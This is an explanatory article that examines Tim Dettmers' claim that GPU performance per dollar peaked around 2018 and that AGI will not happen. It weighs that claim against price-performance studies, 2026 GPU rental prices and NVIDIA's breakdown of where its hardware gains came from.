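# Whether GPU performance gains have plateaued, and what that means for scaling toward AGI

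## The argument that stalled GPUs rule out AGI

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time, and AI developers train and run nearly all large models on them or on similar chips. More computation has tended to give better models, so the price of computation matters to the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do everything a human can do. If GPUs keep delivering more computation per dollar, developers can keep scaling, which means training larger models on more data, without a steep rise in costs. Otherwise, each further step costs far more than the one before. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (10 December 2025) that GPUs have stopped improving and that this is one reason AGI will never arrive.

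### What a GPU does

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. During training, GPUs run text through the model, measure the error in its prediction of the next word, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. When someone uses the trained model, the parameters stay fixed and the GPU generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both training and use consist almost entirely of multiplying large blocks of numbers. The individual multiplications don't depend on one another, so the chip can do many of them at once. According to the textbook chapter *Hardware for AI*, a modern data-centre GPU has roughly a hundred or more "streaming multiprocessors", units with their own arithmetic circuits that work in parallel.

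A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of these a chip can do each second. *Hardware for AI* puts a high-end GPU at around a thousand teraFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations a second, and an ordinary server processor a couple of orders of magnitude lower. The GPU figure assumes reduced precision, which means the chip uses fewer bits to store each number. The FP32 format uses 32 bits, while FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but rounds numbers more coarsely. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA added 16-bit units and tensor cores (circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers) alongside the standard 32-bit units. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the 8-bit formats run twice as fast as the 16-bit one,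 according to the slides of the *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*.

A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move each second between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, has long been scarcer than its arithmetic capacity. AI Engineer's (2025) notes on a talk at its World's Fair conference list arithmetic ahead of memory throughput among the priorities of GPU design.

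An imaginary chip makes the difference concrete. It does 10^15 operations a second and reads 4 terabytes a second, and it runs a model of 100 billion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each. To produce one token for one user, it must read all 100 gigabytes, which takes 25 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes 0.2 milliseconds. So the arithmetic circuits stand idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the FLOP/s would gain this user next to nothing, while storing the parameters at 4 bits would halve the wait. (Operators get around much of this by answering many users at once, since one reading of the parameters then serves all of them.)

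Training uses the arithmetic circuits far better, because the chip processes many words at once. The important quantity for training is the total number of operations, called the training compute. Horace He's *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* gives the example of Meta's model Llama 3, which took 4×10^25 operations. The imaginary chip would need almost 1,300 years for that, and 10,000 of them would need 46 days at full speed, which no real training run reaches. A developer who wants ten times the training compute has to use ten times as many chips, wait ten times as long, find chips that are ten times faster, or combine these. Over the past decade, most of the growth came from using more chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, credits better hardware with only a modest role and points to rising investment and the move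 from a few chips to massive supercomputers.

### Dettmers and low-precision models

Dettmers holds a post at Carnegie Mellon and is a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. He is known for his work on quantization, storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. He developed QLoRA, a method for adapting a large model while its parameters stay in 4-bit form, and built it into bitsandbytes, a software library with millions of downloads a month. He also developed "k-bit inference scaling laws", which relate the number of bits per parameter to how well a model performs for its size. By his account, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs now implement all the findings of that work in hardware.

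Dettmers helped make quantization a source of speed, and he thinks it is nearly exhausted. In a January 2026 post, he recalls leaving efficiency research in August 2024 partly because quantization and other work in the field were bringing diminishing returns. He also did not expect chatbots to bring the productivity gains people needed, so he moved to coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software. The Decoder covered his reaction to a paper on how low precision affects scaling, based on tests of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Dettmers called it "the most important paper in a long time" and took it as clear evidence that the field had reached the limits of quantization. He saw those limits, combined with physical ones, as a "perfect storm" for the end of scale.

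He was making physical arguments even earlier, as a PhD student posting on a web forum as tim_dettmers. He wrote that the brain packs its computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design, and does so on about 20 watts. He argued that a silicon copy would overheat. He doubted that stacking memory in three dimensions would solve the problem, because manufacturing failed so often that it was barely profitable. If he meant to include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor, his point about profitability no longer holds, since HBM is now standard on AI GPUs.

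Others also expected the gains to end, but much later than Dettmers, who puts the peak in 2018. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Ajeya Cotra argued in 2020 that the price of computation would level off after falling to about a millionth of its 2020 level.

### The essay's five claims

The essay grew out of conversations with friends and a Twitter thread in which Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. He later disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text. He dictates his thoughts, has AI turn the transcript into a post in his style, and then edits it. The views are his own, but it is probably unwise to rely heavily on any single word. He does not number his claims, but in order they are as follows.

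1. GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once.
2. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current large models, is close to physically optimal.
3. Linear progress needs exponential resources.
4. So scaling has one or two years left.
5. So AGI, which for Dettmers must include economically meaningful physical work, will not happen.

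Much of this argument rests on the idea that computation is physical. A useful computation has to bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed to combine information, but they help much less with moving it because, according to Dettmers, the resources needed for movement grow with the square of the distance. He gives the example of caches, which are small stores of memory on the chip. L1, L2 and L3 caches use the same technology, but L2 and L3 are bigger, so they lie further from the processing core and respond more slowly. Designers have had to give memory a growing share of each chip, and it now takes up almost all of the area. Dettmers writes that they could easily build a chip that did 10^19 operations a second, but it would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough. The imaginary chip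 above, which is idle 99% of the time, has a milder form of the same problem.

Dettmers then lists what GPU makers have added: 16-bit precision, tensor cores, HBM, the Tensor Memory Accelerator (a unit for moving data around the chip), 8-bit precision and finally 4-bit precision. Each addition brought a one-time jump, and there is little room to reduce precision below 4 bits. He adds that his own research already identified the best number formats, so any further change only trades memory use against speed. He allows that HBM may improve and that chiplets, which are small chips joined in one package, may make manufacturing cheaper. Engineers can also still improve whole racks of GPUs, though he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He does not give a measurement to support the date 2018, or specify which kind of performance he is dividing by which price. The definition matters because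 a chip that had stopped getting faster could still improve on this ratio by getting cheaper.

Dettmers makes a similar argument about the transformer. Its attention layers gather information from distant parts of a text, and its feed-forward layers combine that information. He says the transformer does both in the simplest way available. He concedes that research may still make the gathering more effective, but with diminishing returns. State-space models keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. He sees them as another approach to the same problem and expects very little from them.

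Dettmers gives two reasons for his claim that linear progress needs exponential resources. First, material resources take up space, so they get in each other's way as people gather more of them in one place. Second, ideas overlap. Two independent ideas can together achieve far more than either alone, but in a mature field nearly every new idea refines an old one and adds only a little. His main example is particle physics, where experiments cost billions and mostly rule theories out. He also argues that human brains cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two bigger brains, her own and her baby's. He thinks digital computation is close to a similar limit.

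### How the conclusions depend on the premises

The conclusion that there are "one or two years left" depends on both the hardware claim and the exponential claim. A training run costs roughly its compute divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Suppose, with invented figures, that each equal step in quality takes ten times the compute. If chips also deliver ten times more operations per dollar from one step to the next, the cost stays the same, say $100 million. If chips stop improving, the next three steps cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Dettmers makes this point when he writes that exponential growth in GPUs used to cancel the exponential demands of scaling and no longer does. He also says he believes in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, so he is not denying that scaling works.

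The claim about the transformer is meant to rule out a much better design. With such a design, developers could reach the next level of quality on less compute, so stalled chips would limit progress less.

Even if all three premises are true, the figure of one or two years doesn't follow without an estimate of how much money, power and building capacity the world can put in before it has to stop. Dettmers says that further improvements will become physically infeasible, but he doesn't calculate when. The closest he comes is his expectation about racks. Counted from the essay's date, the one or two years end between December 2026 and December 2027. He also calls the current build-out of data centres reasonable, given how fast the use of models is growing, but precarious.

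To conclude from the end of scaling that AGI will not happen, one must also assume that AGI will not arrive before scaling ends and that no other route leads to it. Dettmers relies here on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He argues that robots learn according to scaling laws much like those of language models, but that the data they need is too expensive to collect. He adds that factories already have specialized machines and that most unsolved robotics problems would not be profitable to solve. Hardly any of this depends on GPUs. A reader who counts only cognitive work as AGI could accept all of it and would still need to be persuaded that computation is running out.

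The other assumption is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Dettmers warns the leading US laboratories that research and software may improve models more than scale does, in which case their hardware would become a liability. He cites the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which in his view reached frontier performance with few resources. That is a way to improve models without adding GPUs. He could answer that new ideas also follow the rule that linear gains take exponential effort, but his argument would then depend mostly on that rule and little on whether GPUs have stalled.

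Dettmers applies the same premises to superintelligence, the idea that a system at or above the human level would improve itself at an ever faster rate. He argues that such a system could not improve GPUs or the transformer much, because little remains to be gained there, and that it would face the same rising costs as anyone else. In his view, it would fill gaps in what AI can do without pushing the frontier outward. He expects AI to spread through the economy through practical uses instead, and he thinks China's emphasis on application is wiser than the American race for the best model.

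### The debate since December 2025

Dan Fu published the best-known reply, an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, within a week. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and vice president of kernels (the small programs that run directly on a GPU) at the cloud company Together AI, which summarized the essay on 17 December in its *Research POV* (2025). On 22 January 2026, he and Dettmers debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers still emphasized the overhead of moving data between memory and processor, while Fu emphasized the performance that existing systems leave unused.

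Fu and Dettmers were closer on what AI is already good for. Fu said that agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, which he regards as about the hardest test for them. Nine days earlier, Dettmers had written that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He is sceptical about AGI and superintelligence but considers the technology useful. By September 2026 he had extended his argument to academic research. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) disputes that the future of research belongs to whoever has the most GPUs, and predicts a renaissance in university laboratories because of their limited resources.

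Four replies to his essay recur, and each goes for a different link in the chain.

- Measured prices: the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures that Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, relays.
- Unused capacity: training runs often put only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic to use, in Fu's estimate as Together AI reports it, so that better software could extract much more from the chips that exist.
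- Capital: companies can pay for more chips even if the chips do not improve, and one forecast discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* put the investment of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion for a single year.
- Continued progress: the best models have gone on improving since December 2025, and many of them, Fu adds, do not yet reflect the newest hardware.

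## How much computing a dollar buys

Whether performance per cost peaked around 2018, as Dettmers claims, depends on which performance and which cost one measures. A GPU has several kinds of speed, and they have improved at very different rates. Its cost can be what the manufacturer spends on making it, what a buyer pays for it, or what a user pays to rent it for an hour. The word "plateau" is no clearer. People who say that GPUs have reached one may mean any of these four things:

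- A dollar buys no more computing now than it did in 2018.
- A dollar buys more than it did in 2018, but the amount now grows more slowly than it used to.
- A dollar buys more only because manufacturers have added new features, and without those features there would be no gain.
- A dollar buys more each year, but AI developers' demand for computing grows faster still.

Taken literally, a peak in 2018 means that a dollar buys no more computing now than it did then, and perhaps less. But Dettmers also lists features that each brought a one-time jump, so he may mean only that the gains depend on new features. On that weaker reading, a dollar keeps buying more computing until manufacturers run out of features to add.

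### Eighteen years of NVIDIA chips

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, covers 102 GPUs that NVIDIA made for data centres up to and including 2025. The researchers fit an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), where Y is either a chip's speed or its speed divided by its launch price, and t is the year. They take logarithms to turn the curve into a straight line, then use ordinary regression to estimate its slope, β. The annual growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

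One study finds that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, taking more than nine years to double. At those rates, a dollar bought roughly 470 times as much arithmetic in 2025 as in 2007, but less than four times as much bandwidth.

Rising prices explain much of the difference. Among the fastest chips of each year, bandwidth grew by 29.6% a year, but launch prices grew by 22.7%, so bandwidth per dollar grew by just 5.6% a year (1.296 / 1.227). In the same chips, 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year, or about 37% a year per dollar. For a chip that serves one user at a time, and so spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, progress has been much closer to 7.8% a year than to 40.8%.

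The study can't show whether progress slowed in 2018, because it fits a single curve to the whole period, which gives only the average rate. The researchers use 32-bit speed for the years before 2016, when NVIDIA's data-centre chips had no 16-bit circuits. The switch to 16-bit speed and the arrival of tensor cores in 2017 both raise the average, and both came before Dettmers's peak.

The 40.8% is approximate for other reasons too. The speeds are theoretical peaks that assume a clock rate a chip can hold only briefly. The prices are even less certain, because NVIDIA typically announces no official price for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own deals. The researchers found no usable price for about a third of the GPUs and left them out of the per-dollar analysis. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes the gains look somewhat smaller than they were.

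The MIT study compares its results with Epoch AI's work from 2023 and 2024, which found a lower rate of improvement, about 30% a year per dollar for both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch included some 170 devices from many manufacturers, some of them rarely used, and treated tensor cores separately from the ordinary arithmetic circuits. The MIT study combines the two because they compete for the same space on a chip. That seems right for this question, since a buyer pays for the whole chip. Epoch has since published a series that tracks what buyers spent their money on, so its older estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

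### Counting bits as well as operations

The newer series measures speed in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. "Huang's law" is an example of what goes wrong without this correction. The law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes how fast the company's chips improve at AI calculations. NVIDIA's 2024 version runs from the P100 chip of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year.

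The thousandfold gain from the P100 to the B200 compares the P100's speed on 16-bit numbers with the B200's speed on 4-bit numbers. The B200's figure also assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without sparsity, the B200 reaches about 10,000 teraFLOP/s. Multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits gives about 300 trillion bit-operations per second for the P100 (19 × 16) and 40,000 trillion for the B200 (10,000 × 4), a gain of about 130-fold. That is still a large gain, but it doesn't account for price.

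The correction works because a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Manufacturers can't keep halving the precision for much longer, so a trend that includes those halvings is of little use for predicting future gains. The US government also uses this measure, which it calls Total Processing Performance, in its rules on which chips companies may export.

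Measuring in bit-operations doesn't remove every advantage of low precision, however. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but on NVIDIA's B300, going from 8 to 4 bits roughly triples it, from 4,500 to 14,000 teraFLOP/s. The chip therefore scores 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. A developer whose model loses too much accuracy at 4 bits gets only the 8-bit performance.

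### What buyers got for their money

For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI divides the total peak bit-operations of all the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, so a chip that few people buy hardly affects the result. The series corrects for inflation and covers 24 chips, including NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

In early 2023, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second. By the end of 2025, it bought 1.4 × 10^12. An exponential curve fitted to all 12 quarters gives a growth rate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Critics of Dettmers cite the 49% figure, but it depends somewhat on the method, since the first and last quarters alone imply about 40%.

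The growth was uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024 it was only about 6% a year. After NVIDIA's Blackwell generation arrived, the computing a dollar bought roughly doubled each year. Epoch's figures for individual chips show why. At the end of 2023, 86% of spending went to NVIDIA's H100 and H200. At 2023 prices, an H100 gave only about a quarter more performance per dollar than the older A100, because it was much faster but also much more expensive. By the end of 2025, 79% of spending went to the GB200 and GB300, both Blackwell chips. The GB200 gave 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 gave 2.33 times as much.

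Part of the flat period was due to US export rules rather than technology. In 2024, buyers spent about $2 billion to $4 billion a quarter on the H20, which NVIDIA designed mainly to comply with those rules. The H20 offers only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so its sales lowered the average by several percent.

These gains have been uneven. In mid-2024 it was reasonable to conclude from these data that GPUs had reached a plateau, but a year later that conclusion would have been plainly wrong. The unevenness also makes it risky to assume that the recent doubling will continue. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the average rose by only 2% or 3%, because most buyers had already switched to Blackwell. The timing of the next large rise depends largely on what Rubin, the next generation, offers for its price.

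Like the MIT researchers, Epoch uses theoretical peak performance. It also uses one representative price for most chips over the whole period. It estimates that price from reported transactions, statements by executives and the value of orders. Actual prices vary by customer, so the true average price could be somewhat higher or lower.

### From the V100 to the GB300

Neither study starts in 2018, so this comparison uses a chip from that year and a recent one. The V100 was NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU in 2018, and buyers spent more on the GB300 than on any other AI chip in late 2025.

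A V100 cost around $10,000 in 2018, though this is rough because there was no single official price. Consumer prices rose by about 29% between then and the end of 2025, which makes it $12,900 in 2025 dollars. Dividing Epoch AI's performance figure for the GB300 by its figure for performance per dollar implies a price of about $42,000. The newer chip therefore costs about 3.3 times as much, so its gain in speed per dollar is its gain in speed divided by 3.3. The speeds below are NVIDIA's peak specifications without sparsity, rounded for the GB300.

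| Measure of performance | V100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Gain per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations (trillions per second) | 2,000 | 60,000 | 30× | 9.2× | 37% |
| 16-bit arithmetic with tensor cores (teraFLOP/s) | 125 | 2,500 | 20× | 6.1× | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 8,000 | 8.9× | 2.7× | 15% |
| 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores (teraFLOP/s) | 15.7 | 80 | 5.1× | 1.6× | 7% |

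By all four measures, a dollar spent on a GB300 buys more computing than a dollar spent on a V100 did in 2018. The gain in plain 32-bit arithmetic is small enough to be in doubt, and there was no gain if a V100 cost $6,400. The other three gains are less doubtful. With a V100 at $8,000, a dollar would still buy about seven times as many bit-operations, five times as much 16-bit arithmetic and twice as much bandwidth.

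Plain 32-bit arithmetic, which uses neither tensor cores nor low precision, improved by about 7% a year, which is close to a plateau. That makes it a natural choice for showing that the gains come only from new features, but it is a poor guide to what a chip can do for AI, because NVIDIA has devoted more and more of its chips to tensor cores. Dettmers himself has given it little weight. In *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (2023), he ranks tensor cores as the most important feature of a GPU, followed by memory bandwidth, the caches, and then FLOP/s, and he recommends no GPU without tensor cores.

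The comparison at 16 bits is fairer. The V100 already had tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't use 8-bit or 4-bit formats, so the sixfold gain can't come from adding any of these features. Larger tensor cores and larger chips did contribute, and manufacturers may or may not be able to repeat those gains. But the result is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. The gain in bit-operations is higher, at ninefold, only because the GB300 is unusually fast at 4 bits.

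Dettmers's case is strongest when GPUs are compared by memory bandwidth. His 2023 guide called bandwidth one of the best single indicators of how fast a GPU with tensor cores will be. He estimated that even in training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, those cores were idle about half the time, waiting for data. To compare the A100 with the V100, he divided their bandwidths, 1,555 by 900, and got a speedup of 1.73. By the same method, the GB300 gives 2.7 times as much speed per dollar as the V100, which means speed per dollar takes almost five years to double.

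Memory bandwidth per dollar fell from the A100 to the H100. Epoch's figures imply a price of about $12,600 for an A100 and $32,000 for an H100 bought in 2023, both in 2025 dollars. The H100 moves about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it offered roughly 15% less bandwidth per dollar than the version of the A100 in Dettmers's example. A user whose work was limited mainly by memory had good reason in 2023 to think that progress had stopped.

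The starting year also affects the result. According to Epoch, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price in constant dollars but is about 200 times as powerful, which makes it about 37 times better value. It is only nine times better value than a V100, so the V100 must have been about four times better value than the P100, released just a year earlier. Tensor cores account for most of that jump. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year measured from the P100, but by 37% measured from the V100. A count that starts in 2018 begins just after an unusually large improvement, so later progress looks slower by comparison. This is some evidence that the gains have slowed, but it is weak because it rests on only three chips.

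### Production cost, sale price and rent

All these figures use sale prices for NVIDIA's chips, which include the seller's profit margin and can change even when the technology doesn't. Dettmers's argument, however, is about physics, and the effects of a physical limit should show up first in the cost of producing a given amount of computing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $10,000. Its successor is eight times as fast, costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. Performance per dollar of production cost has quadrupled, but performance per dollar the buyer pays has only doubled, because the seller's margin has grown. If competition later forced the price down, buyers would get more performance per dollar without any progress in engineering.

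Epoch AI says that NVIDIA's margin is relatively high, but neither Epoch nor the MIT researchers estimate NVIDIA's production costs. Google's chips suggest how much the margin could matter. At the end of 2025, the TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while the GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. But Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's margin. An outside buyer would probably have had to pay more for a TPU. So the gap reflects both the margin and the design of the chip, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

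It also matters whether the price includes the rest of the server. Epoch AI's older series divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, while its newer one counts only the GPU. This difference became more important in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by much more than the extra cost. Epoch's series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include these increases. A dollar spent on a complete server may well have bought less computing in early 2026 than a few months before, even though the GPUs were the same.

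Many developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. For a while, rents fell, as one would expect for ageing hardware. In the first half of 2023, a one-year contract for an H100 typically cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By October 2025 the range was $1.45 to $1.95. Many people expected rents to fall further as Blackwell chips became available.

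Instead, the typical price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the H100's peak speed, a dollar of rent bought about 2.1 × 10^18 16-bit operations in October and only 1.5 × 10^18 in March, so performance per dollar fell by more than a quarter for these customers. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase in rents mainly to AI agents and to image and video generation, which use a great deal of computing. It also reports that high server prices led some operators to delay or abandon new capacity. By April, one-year contracts cost between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour, and GPUs offered without a long-term contract had been sold out since February. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market, because it sells data on it and helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, but other sources also show rents rising.

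On 7 September 2026, renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to data from the computing marketplace Ornn reported on a Korean news site by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The price then seems to have eased, though the measures differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. In late October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited Ornn data, shared by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

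These figures aren't directly comparable, because an hour costs less on a one-year contract than on demand, and large cloud companies charge more than small ones. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for a company that rents out GPUs, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for an H100 on demand, with a median near $3.39. Rents have clearly risen, but the exact increase is uncertain, and comparing October's $3.53 with the $1.70 of a year earlier doesn't show that they doubled.

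Rising rents mean that there aren't enough GPUs. If customers could get as many Blackwell chips as they wanted at the normal price, few would pay more for an H100 than they did the year before. 정 reports that companies turned to the H100 because they could not get enough of the newer chips. A halt in progress could also keep rents high, because an old chip holds its value if new ones are no better, but it can't explain how fast rents changed. According to Tunguz (2026), the rent for the same chip, the B200, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in about six weeks in the spring of 2026.

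The relative rents of different chips are more informative, because they show how much customers value each kind of performance. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but about 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory. In September it cost 39% more to rent. Customers were thus willing to pay a good deal for better memory alone, which supports Dettmers's view that memory often limits a GPU. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed and cost 2.1 times as much to rent, so renters got only about 10% more arithmetic per dollar from the newer chip. That is much less than the advantage Epoch finds for buyers of Blackwell chips. Rents swing too much from week to week for one day's prices to be conclusive, but the comparison suggests that owners were keeping much of the benefit of better hardware. SemiAnalysis adds that the H100 can still be the best value for some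 training work.

Demand for AI computing is also growing faster than GPU price-performance. The MIT study cites estimates that the computing AI needs doubles every 6 to 10 months, while at Epoch's average rate the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 20 months. To keep up, developers would have to multiply their spending by 1.5 to 2.7 every year. Even in 2025, the best year in Epoch's series, the computing a dollar buys took about 12 months to double.

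## Which hardware gains can be repeated

Dettmers places his six one-time features after a peak around 2018, but 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory arrived earlier. NVIDIA's P100 already had high-bandwidth memory in 2016. Only the Tensor Memory Accelerator and the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats clearly came later. His broader point could still hold, because if past gains came from sources that are now nearly exhausted, progress will slow whatever happened in 2018. Whether it holds depends on how much each source has contributed to past gains and how much more it can add.

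### Where a thousandfold gain came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning*, by NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023), breaks down the company's progress from the K20X of 2012, which did 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, which does 4,000 trillion. That is a gain of 1,015 times. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Blackwell and put the gain at 5,000 times in 12 years.

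| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X generation to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work, including tensor cores | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies in one package | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The factors multiply to roughly the right totals. Dally gave no new figure for instructions in 2026, so the table repeats the 2023 figure.

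Despite the match, the individual factors may not be exact. The list also omits power and price. The K20X drew 235 watts and the H100 draws 700, so the gain per watt was nearer 340 times. A second die doubles a chip's speed, but the buyer pays for two dies.

Blackwell is twenty times as fast as the V100 at 16-bit arithmetic. It has about ten times as many transistors, 208 billion against 21 billion. Adding a second die doubled the count, and denser circuits multiplied it by five. The remaining doubling in speed came largely from giving tensor cores a larger share of the chip.

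### Transistors, dies and memory

Smaller transistors let designers fit more circuits on a chip, and each transistor takes less energy to switch. Dally points out that between the 28 and 4 nanometre manufacturing processes, the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a factor of just under three, although the names imply a factor of seven. He credits process improvements with a threefold gain in performance per watt over 12 years, or about 10% a year.

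Cost per transistor has nearly stopped falling. TSMC says its 3-nanometre process fits about 1.3 times as many transistors into a typical chip as its 5-nanometre process, and its 2-nanometre process adds about 15% more. TSMC doesn't publish prices, but trade-press reports put a wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, at roughly $17,000 for the 5-nanometre process, $20,000 for the 3-nanometre and $30,000 for the 2-nanometre. On those figures, a transistor became about 10% cheaper from 5 to 3 nanometres and about 30% more expensive from 3 to 2. Large customers negotiate, so the true numbers may differ.

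This matters less for GPUs than one might expect, because silicon is a small part of their price. About 60 of the largest dies fit on a wafer, so the silicon for a two-die Blackwell chip costs perhaps $600 before accounting for defects, while a GB300 sells for around $42,000. Memory, packaging, development and NVIDIA's margin make up most of the rest.

Manufacturers can keep adding dies to a chip. A lithography machine can't print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so NVIDIA joined two in Blackwell and plans four in Rubin Ultra. Each added die makes the chip faster, and shorter connections between dies save some energy. But adding dies improves performance per dollar only if the rest of the system costs less per die.

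Manufacturers have improved high-bandwidth memory (HBM) repeatedly, so it doesn't fit well on a list of one-time features. The V100's memory moved 900 gigabytes a second, and Rubin's moves about 22,000. SemiAnalysis reports in *InferenceX Articles* that bandwidth usually increases by a factor of two to three per GPU generation, but that memory latency, the wait before data starts to arrive, hasn't improved at all and HBM prices keep rising. It is unclear how much of any further improvement buyers will get for the same money.

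### Tensor cores and sparsity

A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before it calculates anything. In Dally's figures, which all assume an old 45-nanometre process, this overhead is about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

A tensor-core instruction uses 110 picojoules to do 128 operations, plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead. This cuts the energy per operation from 15.8 to 1.1 picojoules, a gain of about 14 times, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. Dettmers is right that this gain cannot be repeated. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would yield only 12% more arithmetic for the same energy.

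Sparsity has improved performance much less than the table suggests. To use it on the A100 and later chips, developers have to remove half of a model's weights and then retrain the model to recover its accuracy. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that nobody used sparsity because of this extra work. If so, the practical gain from the K20X to Blackwell was closer to 2,500 times than 5,000.

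Rubin applies the same pattern to activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs. The chip chooses which values to drop during the computation, so the developer doesn't need to retrain the model. In attention, for example, it discards half of the scores before the next step. This may make a theoretical gain achievable in practice, but Ibarra and colleagues note that NVIDIA has published no accuracy data.

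### Fewer bits

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles speed because the same wires and registers carry twice as many numbers. The multiplier shrinks even more because it combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so half the bits means a quarter of the work. In Dally's table, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. But the circuits that add up the results need higher precision and shrink less, so chips usually gain a factor of two rather than four.

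Only two halvings separate 4 bits from 1 bit, and 4 bits already leave just 16 possible values. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format gets by with so few through two tricks, which Dally explained in Singapore:

- **Scaling in small groups.** Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so the 16 values can fit the range of that group instead of a whole layer. This adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5.
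- **Clipping.** Suppose a few weights lie as far out as ±0.8, but most lie within ±0.2. Spreading 16 evenly spaced values over the full range puts them 0.107 apart. Cutting the range off at ±0.2 puts them 0.027 apart, which represents most weights four times as finely at the cost of larger errors on the outliers.

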